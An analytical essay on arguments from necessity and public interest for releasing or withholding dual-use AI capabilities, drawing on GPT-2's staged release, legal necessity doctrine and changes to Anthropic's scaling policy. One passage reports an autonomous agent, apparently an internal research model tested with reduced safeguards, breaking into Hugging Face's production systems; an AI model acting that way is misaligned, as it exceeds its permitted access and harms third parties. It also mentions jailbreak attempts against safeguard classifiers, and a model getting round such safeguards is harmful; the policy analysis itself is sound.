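# Necessity and public-interest arguments for releasing or withholding dual-use AI capabilities

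## Dual-use capabilities and the ways of releasing them

A dual-use capability is an AI model's ability to help substantially with both legitimate work and serious harm. Developers whose models have such capabilities must decide who may use them, and since 2019 several have defended their decisions in public. Some argue from necessity, claiming that an act they would normally rule out is justified because nothing less would avert a grave harm. Others appeal to the public interest, claiming that the act does the public more good than harm, whether or not there were alternatives. People have used each argument both for releasing capabilities and for withholding them.

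The plainest example is in software security, where a model that finds a flaw in a program and writes code to exploit it helps both the maintainer who wants to repair the program and the thief who wants to get in. The two may type the same request. In biology, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a test in June 2026 involving adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and they outperformed specialised protein models although nobody had trained them for the task. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is some way from designing a pathogen, but Anthropic took it as a warning that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. In cryptography, engineers who learn of a faster way to recover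 a cipher's secret key know to replace the cipher, but anyone who has stored intercepted messages can use the same method to read them.

The word "substantial" matters in the definition. A grammar checker improves phishing emails too, and nobody proposes to lock it up.

Release means giving people outside the developer access to a model, its weights or a finding made with it. People who have access only to the model send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. The weights are the model's numerical parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model without anyone's permission. A finding is something the model produces, such as a description of a software flaw, a protein sequence or an attack on a cipher. It may fit on one page, and people can use it without access to the model. A developer can therefore publish a finding without releasing the model, or offer access to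 the model while withholding its most dangerous findings.

### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Disputes over dual-use capabilities mostly concern four options: internal use only, gated access, general availability with safeguards, and open weights. The more open the option, the less able the developer is to see what people do with the model or to reverse its decision.

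When a developer uses a model only internally, it keeps full control over it. Staff can log each query, retrain the model or delete it. But outsiders cannot check what the developer reports, and in the extreme case, as Solaiman notes, they may not know that the system exists. Internal use can also affect people outside the company. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), OpenAI investigated and identified the main driver as an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards.

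Gated access lets vetted people or organisations use a model that stays on the developer's servers. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 this way in June 2026, giving access to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and lifting the safeguards against cyberattack requests. The developer can watch the traffic (Anthropic keeps it for 30 days to look for attacks that stretch over many requests), alter the model and close accounts. It sees less of what customers do on their end, and Solaiman points out that it cannot fully monitor whether users share credentials or let a colleague look on. Vetting is even less effective once the weights leave the developer's servers. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with hosted access only, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

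General availability opens the developer's service to anyone who signs up, usually with safeguards. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched alongside Mythos 5, uses the same underlying model but adds classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older, weaker model replies instead. Anthropic said this affected under 5 percent of sessions and admitted that it had set the classifiers to catch harmless requests too, including most of those about biology. It can loosen or tighten the classifiers at any time because they run on its own machines. They are not guaranteed to stop a determined user. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards, but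 the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors it launched in November. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine apply for access to Mythos.

A developer can also quickly withdraw a hosted model altogether. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) records that the order did not require a general shutdown, but that Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic later restored access. Withdrawal stops further use, but customers keep the code, protein designs and flaw reports they already have, and any rival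 model trained on the model's answers remains.

Open weights are parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Old copies remain even if the developer publishes a better version, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* nobody can recall them. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do afterwards. Researchers also struggle to track how far such models have spread, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes partly to the growing number of models that people release and share. But outsiders can inspect and adapt the model, and they can run it on confidential material without showing it to a supplier.

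People who are allowed to use a model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which determines who may have a component of an AI system, from access, which also depends on computing resources and ease of use. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models need. A small hospital can download those weights but would struggle to run them, while a state agency would not. An easy-to-use interface can also make a model accessible to people with little computer literacy, whatever the developer decided about the weights.

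### GPT-2

The first prominent attempt to use delay as a safeguard involved GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by present standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, described the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. OpenAI released a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

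OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, and claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

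In May the company moved from refusal to what it called staged release. It would publish a family of models from smallest to largest, leaving time after each stage to study the effects. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the unreleased models under agreement. OpenAI published the largest weights on 5 November, by Commey's count 264 days after the announcement. Commey compares GPT-2 with four more recent releases. Three had their weights published on the day they were announced, and the fourth, Kimi K3, eleven days later. Five cases are too few to establish a trend, but GPT-2's delay looks unusual among them.

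The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was among the critics of the decision. In February 2019 it complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and had let journalists but not academics try the full model. It also rejected OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a computer-security term for keeping a flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it and then publishing it. GPT-2 had no vendor to warn and no patch to wait for, and in February it had no release date either. The staged release plan in May partly answered the complaint about the date, but the rest of the objection stood, because public scepticism towards fake text, unlike a patch, does not arrive on a particular day.

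In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang argued more generally that society has to restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about a bomb protects nobody from it. Zhang thought publicity was a better defence against deceptive technologies, which lose most of their force once people know what they can do, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to deceive, since OpenAI's showpiece story about unicorns was inconsistent about whether the animals had one horn or four. The same magazine published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which, like Zhang's article, had little data to support it. It objected that Photoshop was a poor guide because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

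*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, reports that after the company withheld GPT-2, one student at the Technical University of Munich replicated it and decided against publishing, while students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Vanya Cohen, of the Brown group, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools available for spotting fake text. Others thought withholding it set a worthwhile precedent even though the model was easy to copy.

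OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation for signs that GPT-2 was being misused. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to abuse the model, but only a few explicit plans and no direct misuse in public forums. The people involved showed little technical understanding. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that the model could still do harm by training it further on extremist texts from four ideologies, after which it produced synthetic propaganda for each. In a Cornell survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI cited that small difference as a reason to release the full model. It also released a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, while acknowledging that the detector would help forgers evade detection.

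This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Forum monitoring can detect amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues concede that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. OpenAI also made its observations before it published the largest weights. Nine months of little observed misuse under restriction therefore cannot show that releasing those weights was safe or that withholding them prevented any harm.

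### Information hazards and safety frameworks

OpenAI believed that press coverage of its own announcement had set off the online discussion of abusing GPT-2, which had faded by mid-May. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) had already named this kind of effect. It defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible encourages others to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent possibility, even one already published, and so saves an adversary from searching for it.

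These distinctions complicate the choice between releasing and withholding. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 but published the idea, along with a paper explaining the method and a warning about how bad actors might use the result. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. However, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, urges AI companies to consider that a developer can later release what it has withheld but cannot take back what it has released. This asymmetry is a good reason for caution under deep uncertainty, but it is not decisive, because delay can also do irreversible harm if a defender suffers an attack that the withheld tool would have stopped.

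In 2019 OpenAI had no settled procedure for weighing such things, and Solaiman and colleagues called for principled ways of doing so. The main instrument developers have adopted since is the safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Commey describes it, the company defines capability thresholds in advance, and a model that crosses one triggers stronger evaluations, tighter deployment safeguards and better security for the weights. Commey considers such thresholds coherent but incomplete, because two equally capable models may need different treatment if, for example, attackers can already get an equivalent of one of them elsewhere. Releasing that model carries less marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. OpenAI used similar reasoning in May 2019,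 when it defended publishing its second model partly on the ground that many others could already train something similar.

Developers and their critics have taken four main positions on whether and how to release dual-use capabilities. The first is that rivals will build and release the capability regardless, so a careful developer who holds back only leaves it to others to do so. The second is that open release does the public more good than harm because it spreads research, defensive work and power beyond a few companies. The third is that there should be a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get a capability before the public does, as Anthropic arranged with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The fourth is that some models and findings are too dangerous to release in full, or at all, as many scientists argued about the papers showing how H5N1 bird flu could spread between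 mammals.

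## What an argument from necessity has to show

A supporter of any of these positions can argue from the public interest or from necessity. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both compare a harm done with a harm avoided. Suppose a security researcher finds a flaw in a brand of home router, reports it, and learns that the vendor will not fix it. The researcher could argue from the public interest that publishing the flaw would do more good than harm, since buyers could choose a better router and programmers could avoid the mistake. This argument does not depend on an emergency. The researcher could instead argue from necessity, conceding that people should normally keep unfixed flaws quiet but claiming that criminals are already breaking into the routers and that only publication will stop them.

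The necessity argument takes more proof than the public-interest argument because the researcher has to rule out every less harmful course, including those that nobody has tried. If publication would prevent 100 break-ins and cause 60, it does more good than harm, so the public-interest argument succeeds. But if a private letter to the routers' owners would prevent the same 100 break-ins and cause only 5, publication is not necessary, even though it is still better than silence.

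An argument from necessity also has to show why a rule should be set aside. People adopt rules against certain acts partly because they distrust case-by-case judgement under pressure, and partly to protect the people those acts would harm. If a plausible estimate of the benefits were enough to set such a rule aside, the rule would give little protection in the cases it exists for.

Many decisions about dual-use capabilities don't break a rule that necessity would have to excuse. A company is normally free to withhold its products, so a developer that withholds a model seldom needs to plead necessity, unless it has promised to publish or has a duty to warn people of a danger it has found. A developer does need to plead necessity when it releases a model that its own safety framework would require it to withhold.

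### Choice of evils

The best-known version of the necessity defence in criminal law is in the Model Penal Code, a draft statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for legislatures to copy. Under section 3.02, which the encyclopedia article *Justification* reproduces, conduct is justifiable if the person believes it is necessary to avoid an evil to themselves or someone else, and if that evil is greater than the one targeted by the law they are charged with breaking. The defence is unavailable if the law already provides for the situation or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the defence. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard would qualify.

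The defendant must believe that the act is necessary, but according to the treatise *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the judge or jury decides which harm was the lesser. A defendant who recklessly or negligently caused the dilemma cannot use the necessity defence against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence.

The Code does not require the evil to be imminent. Hawaii's legislators kept most of its wording in the *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, but added the word "imminent". The *Choice of evils* section of the Colorado Revised Statutes goes further, requiring the conduct to be an emergency measure against an injury that is about to occur, in a situation that arose "through no conduct of the actor". Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* documents that the federal government and a majority of states have refused to enact the necessity defence in any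 form, and that the remaining states restrict it heavily.

Legal traditions disagree most sharply about whether necessity can justify killing. In the English case *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy, and Lord Coleridge held that a person's highest duty may be to sacrifice their own life. Lyons (2013) contrasts this tradition with the Model Penal Code, which in some circumstances allows people to kill innocents to avert a greater harm.

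### The Danube dams

International law has a stricter test. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state may not plead necessity for breaking an obligation to other states unless its act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the state owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the obligation excludes it or the state contributed to the situation. Under Article 26, no plea can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of genocide or torture. According to its commentary, *State responsibility*, the Commission phrased Article 25 in the negative ("may not be invoked ... unless") partly because it feared abuse.

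The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of this article in the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build two systems of locks on the Danube to generate electricity, improve navigation and protect the banks from floods. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it in October. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity", arguing that the project would damage wetlands and groundwater and reduce the yield of the riverside wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

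The International Court of Justice readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but not that Hungary had established a grave and imminent peril. Hungary itself had spoken of uncertainties and asked for more studies, and the court held that fear of a possible peril is not enough. Much of the danger depended on how far the operators would limit the power plant to peak hours, which the two countries had not yet settled. People digging out building materials had deepened the riverbed near Budapest before 1980. The court reached these conclusions without deciding which country had the better science.

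Hungary had other options. It could have tipped gravel into the river below the dam, or treated river water for Budapest to drink. Both would have cost more, but the judges held that cost did not decide the question. Hungary had also helped cause the situation. It had signed the treaty after many technical studies, asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, and stopped work three months later.

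Even a successful plea would have given Hungary only limited relief. Necessity can excuse a state for failing to perform a treaty, but it does not end the treaty, and the state must resume performance as soon as the necessity ends. Hungary conceded that it would owe its partner compensation either way.

Czechoslovakia responded by damming the river on its own territory in October 1992, diverting 80 to 90 percent of the water for its own use. Slovakia, its successor, argued that this could count as a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful response to another state's breach. The judges agreed that Hungary had acted wrongfully first, but held that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because it was out of proportion to Hungary's breach.

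A stronger case arose in March 1967, when the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and spilled oil that threatened the coast. After several remedies failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. The *State responsibility* commentary records that Britain gave no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger and the failure of all other means, and that no state protested.

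Article 25 has less legal authority than its frequent use suggests. Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, points out that the judges in the Danube case cited only the Commission's draft when they declared necessity part of customary law, and that the Commission then cited the judges in support of its final text. Sloane also warns against treating legal concepts as equivalent just because they share a name. Developers are not states, and releasing a model does not usually break a treaty or a criminal statute. The conditions are still useful here as a standard for judging arguments.

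### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer considered whether a state could ever justifiably attack civilians. The standard example is the British bombing of German cities in the early 1940s. According to *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, Walzer's answer is that a state may set aside the usual rules only if it is the victim of aggression, is about to be defeated, and would suffer a catastrophe if it lost, such as extreme and widespread violations of human rights. Walzer called this a supreme emergency.

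One objection is that the exemption is incoherent. Colaner notes that it seems to make just war theory paradoxical, since a state may never target civilians and yet sometimes may. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, presents a reading that avoids the contradiction by treating the situation as a moral tragedy, in which every available option involves a severe wrong. On that reading the rule still binds, and a leader who breaks it is answerable for doing so. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer more directly, arguing that the exemption is tightly limited and fits Walzer's wider views about the value of political community.

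Another worry is that the exemption will not stay exceptional. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if supreme emergencies exist as Walzer describes them, every situation that justifies a state in waging war must be one. Then either justified wars are much rarer than people suppose, or the exemption is available in all of them. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron considers whether the idea is neutral, so that an enemy could invoke it too. This is a good test of any plea of necessity. If the people making the plea would reject it from an opponent with the same evidence, they are probably relying on trust in themselves rather than on the emergency.

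### Foreseen harm and thresholds

Developers who release a dual-use capability normally intend the legitimate uses and merely foresee the harmful ones, whereas a state that bombs a city intends to hit it. The doctrine of double effect gives moral weight to this difference between intending harm and foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation, under which a person may do something with both a good and a bad effect on four conditions: the act must be good or indifferent in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a "proportionately grave reason" for permitting the bad effect.

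Publishing the router flaw could satisfy the first three conditions. The researcher wants owners to protect themselves and does not rely on break-ins to bring that about. Publishing would not satisfy all three if the researcher were counting on break-ins to embarrass the vendor into a repair, because the harm would then be the means. In the ordinary case, the decision depends on whether the reason for publishing is grave enough, which good intentions do not establish.

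Some philosophers reject the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* reports their objection that foreseeing a harm with certainty is no different from intending it. It also describes what the legal scholar Leo Katz calls "avoision", in which people evade a prohibition by finding another purpose for the same act. A related doctrine holds that people do not cause a death if they only enable someone else to cause it, or only hasten one that was about to happen. A developer might rely on this doctrine because the criminal who misuses a model does the damage, but the doctrine permits enabling a death only when the consequences are good enough.

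Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results, disagree about whether a good enough result can ever justify such an act. Absolutists hold that it cannot, while threshold deontologists hold that the prohibition gives way once the consequences of keeping it become dire enough. In the encyclopedia's example, someone might be forbidden to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permitted to do so to save a thousand. The threshold may be fixed, or it may rise with the seriousness of the wrong.

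Let *A* be the harm an act averts and *H* the harm it does. A public-interest argument requires *A* > *H*. A sliding threshold requires, roughly, *A* > *kH*, where *k* is greater than 1 and larger for graver wrongs. Critics object that nobody can explain why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. They also find it odd that, when the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may be permissible to endanger one more person so that the threshold is met and an innocent can be killed to save them all. Some say that a sliding threshold is only consequentialism with extra weight on one's own wrongdoing. These objections count against any precise value of *k*, but not against the main idea that someone who breaks a protective rule should be able to show much more than a narrow surplus of good.

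Thresholds can also count against withholding. Some philosophers argue that permissions, like prohibitions, give way when the results would be awful enough. If so, a developer would lose its ordinary freedom to withhold a tool when doing so would allow a catastrophe that the tool would have prevented.

Few ethicists have applied these doctrines to the release of AI capabilities. The closest legal treatment, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), concerns AI development and the human right to life. Its test is whether a loss of life caused by AI would be proportionate to a legitimate aim, and it concludes that neither medical research nor national defence could justify development that ended in human extinction. This conclusion is hard to dispute, but it does not help much with release decisions, where people mostly disagree about how likely the disaster is and how much one release would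 add to the risk.

### Five conditions

Together these sources yield five conditions for a plea of necessity about a dual-use capability.

1. There is a grave and near peril. The evidence available at the time must establish it, and it must be close or, if distant, practically certain to come.
2. The act would avert the peril. The legal texts only imply this, but it needs stating, because the last option left may still be useless.
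3. No less harmful means would do. An alternative counts even if it costs more or is less convenient, and so does joint action with others, as the *State responsibility* commentary specifies.
4. The harm done is proportionate to the harm averted, on a reasonable view of everyone's interests and not only those of the person acting.
5. The actor did not help create the peril. A trivial contribution does not matter, but a substantial one defeats the plea.

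The person pleading necessity must show that all five conditions hold at once. The first condition's demand for evidence applies equally to a developer who releases a model for fear of what others may do and to one who breaks a promise to publish for fear of what users may do. According to the commentary, the plea may succeed without certainty, even if experts disagree about the future, provided the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the peril.

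The fifth condition is the most open to challenge. If a careless camper starts a forest fire and can save a village only by cutting down a neighbour's trees, the camper should cut them down, despite having caused the emergency. But because the camper is responsible for the fire, they owe the neighbour compensation. So the condition bears more on what someone may be excused for, and what they owe afterwards, than on what they should do next.

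### Standing pressures and self-declared exceptions

Some pressures, such as competition, have no clear beginning or end, but that alone does not rule them out as emergencies. The judges in the Danube case accepted that a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain and inevitable. A slow danger may also become urgent at a particular time. In 1893 Russia banned sealing in an area of the high seas because unrestricted hunting threatened to wipe out the fur seals there. The threat was not new, but the government had reason to act at once because a hunting season was about to open.

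An obligation suspended by necessity is supposed to resume when the necessity ends. If the pressure is permanent, the obligation never resumes, and whoever pleaded necessity has in effect repealed the rule. A permanent pressure is therefore a better reason to change the rule openly and for everyone than to claim an exception. For example, governments concluded a convention on intervening against oil pollution at sea after the Torrey Canyon disaster, and Russia offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement with Britain when it announced its sealing ban.

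Changing a rule takes time, and other people may refuse to cooperate. A plea of necessity might still cover breaking the rule in the meantime, if the wait is short. In 1837 British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a vessel carrying recruits and supplies to insurgents in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded proof of a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, agreed that such an exception should last for the shortest possible period. Webster was writing about armed force, and his standard is too strict for most other acts. Still, a developer would find it hard to plead emergency for a release it has spent months preparing.

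A deeper objection is that if the party that benefits from an exception also decides when it applies, the rule binds that party only when it is willing to be bound. On 4 August 1914, as German troops invaded neutral Belgium, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law. The legal remedy is to have someone else judge. In a criminal trial, a court or jury weighs the harm done against the harm avoided, and the International Court of Justice held that a state invoking necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. Sloane replies that international law has no reliable equivalent of the courts and legislatures that limit necessity claims within a country.

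Developers are often in a similar position. They hold most of the evidence about their own models, and outsiders may be able to assess it only after the release. If the weights are open, that is too late to protect anyone. This is a reason to give little weight to a claim of necessity whose evidence outsiders cannot examine, though the claim may still be true, since real emergencies do arise before anyone can arrange an independent review.

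### A router flaw that the vendor will not fix

The router case shows how the conditions work together. Suppose 10,000 of the routers are in use, the flaw lets an outsider take control of them, and criminals are breaking into 300 a week. The vendor will replace them all in 20 weeks and refuses to act sooner. The peril is grave and has already begun. If the researcher had known only that somebody might discover the flaw one day, the plea would fail for the same reason Hungary's did.

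Whether publication would avert the harm depends on what owners can do with the news. If they could block the attack by switching off the router's remote-administration feature, a public warning would protect anyone who followed it. Without such a workaround, owners could do little except unplug the router, while more criminals would learn where to look.

The researcher must next try less harmful means, even if they are tedious. A government cybersecurity agency might persuade the vendor to act, and internet providers could contact their customers privately or block the malicious traffic. If all of these fail, necessity justifies publishing a warning that names the router and explains the workaround, but not the attack code, because owners do not need the code to protect themselves.

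Proportionality depends on how the warning compares with silence. If the researcher says nothing, the criminals break into 6,000 routers over the 20 weeks. The warning might lead 7,000 owners to switch off the feature within a week, but also help other criminals find the flaw and break into all of the remaining 3,000 routers. The total would then be at most 3,300, including the 300 break-ins of that first week, so the warning would at least pass the public-interest test.

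But the warning helps some router owners and harms others. Without it, if the criminals choose at random, each router has a 60 percent chance of a break-in, so about 1,200 of the 3,000 unprotected routers would escape. The warning leads to break-ins on those 1,200 but prevents at least 3,900 among the other 7,000. It therefore prevents a little over three times as much harm as it causes, and it passes unless *k* is higher than that. If the unprotected routers were mostly in small clinics and the others in holiday homes, counting routers would be the wrong way to measure the harm.

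The remaining question is whether the researcher helped create the peril. The researcher found the flaw but did not cause it, since the vendor wrote the faulty software and refused to repair it. The answer would change if the researcher had demonstrated the attack at a conference and the criminals had copied it. The warning would still be the best course for the owners, but the researcher would share responsibility for the break-ins and could not claim to have been forced into publishing through no fault of their own.

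A successful plea in this case would not entitle the researcher to publish the attack code later or to skip the vendor next time. If vendors ignored reports so often that the same emergency came up every month, the researcher would do better to give every vendor the same deadline with each report and publish when it expired.

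## The argument that rivals leave no choice

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise it had first made in 2023, and gave its competitors' behaviour as a main reason. It had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise and defended the change with a short argument:

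1. The total risk of catastrophe from AI depends on what all developers do.
2. Society should therefore care about the total, and not only about one developer's share of it.
3. If a careful developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
4. The careful developer meanwhile loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
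5. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe, so a careful developer should not promise one in advance.

Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept the passage in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

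This claim is stronger than the common objection that restraint is useless because somebody else will go ahead. A useless pause would cost the developer money without endangering anyone, but Anthropic's argument requires that a pause increase the danger. Suppose careless developers create a 5 percent chance of disaster and a careful one adds 1 percentage point by carrying on. If the careful developer paused, the total would fall from 6 percent to 5. Carrying on is safer only if its research, example or lobbying lowers the others' 5 percent by more than one point. Anthropic's policy gives no figure for either the added risk or the reduction.

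### What Anthropic promised before and promises now

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below a defined threshold or the company had already put the next set of safeguards in place. The company aimed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level in absolute terms.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is clearest for models that could replace the world-leading specialists a team would need to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model, whether used or stolen, will not make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require about the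 fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, called ASL-3, which include classifiers, vetting of trusted users and controls against theft. It also promises to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the old policy presented some of the industry-wide recommendations as commitments that Anthropic made on its own.

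Anthropic added requirements to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and defends going ahead partly because its own systems add little to that risk, it must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. It must also explain how much the comparison affected the decision and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, in addition to the chief executive's.

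Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition when it announced version 3.0. It said its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. It added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards it had once envisaged might be impossible for one company to implement. RAND calls its highest security level "currently not possible".

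That last difficulty would exist even if Anthropic had no rivals. By the old policy's reasoning, a company that cannot secure a dangerous model has a good reason to stop. That inability becomes a reason to continue only when combined with the claim that stopping would leave AI development to someone worse. The policy change therefore depends more on the competitive argument than its place in the list of reasons might suggest.

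Some of the dispute is about how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers should treat the new text as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

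### Competitor clauses

Anthropic did keep some promises that depend on its rivals, in Appendix A of the policy. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, a term tied to the automation of AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier speed, plausibly because of automation. The promises are these:

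- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
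- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover the situation that prompted the change. When several developers are close together and one is careless, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its competitors are safe, so it has promised no delay. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

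Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model is highly capable, and it revised the definition in April and July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. Rivals cannot rely much on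 a promise that depends on such a disputed measurement.

OpenAI adopted a competitor clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic. In an update to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

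OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect. It keeps the safeguards in place until OpenAI has shown that a rival has released something dangerous, whereas the promise to delay in Anthropic's appendix does not apply until Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals, which is hard to get. OpenAI's wording therefore favours caution when a developer is unsure what its competitors are doing, while Anthropic's leaves the company free to choose. And if "more protective" means more protective than the rival, two developers with OpenAI's clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could go as low as the other.

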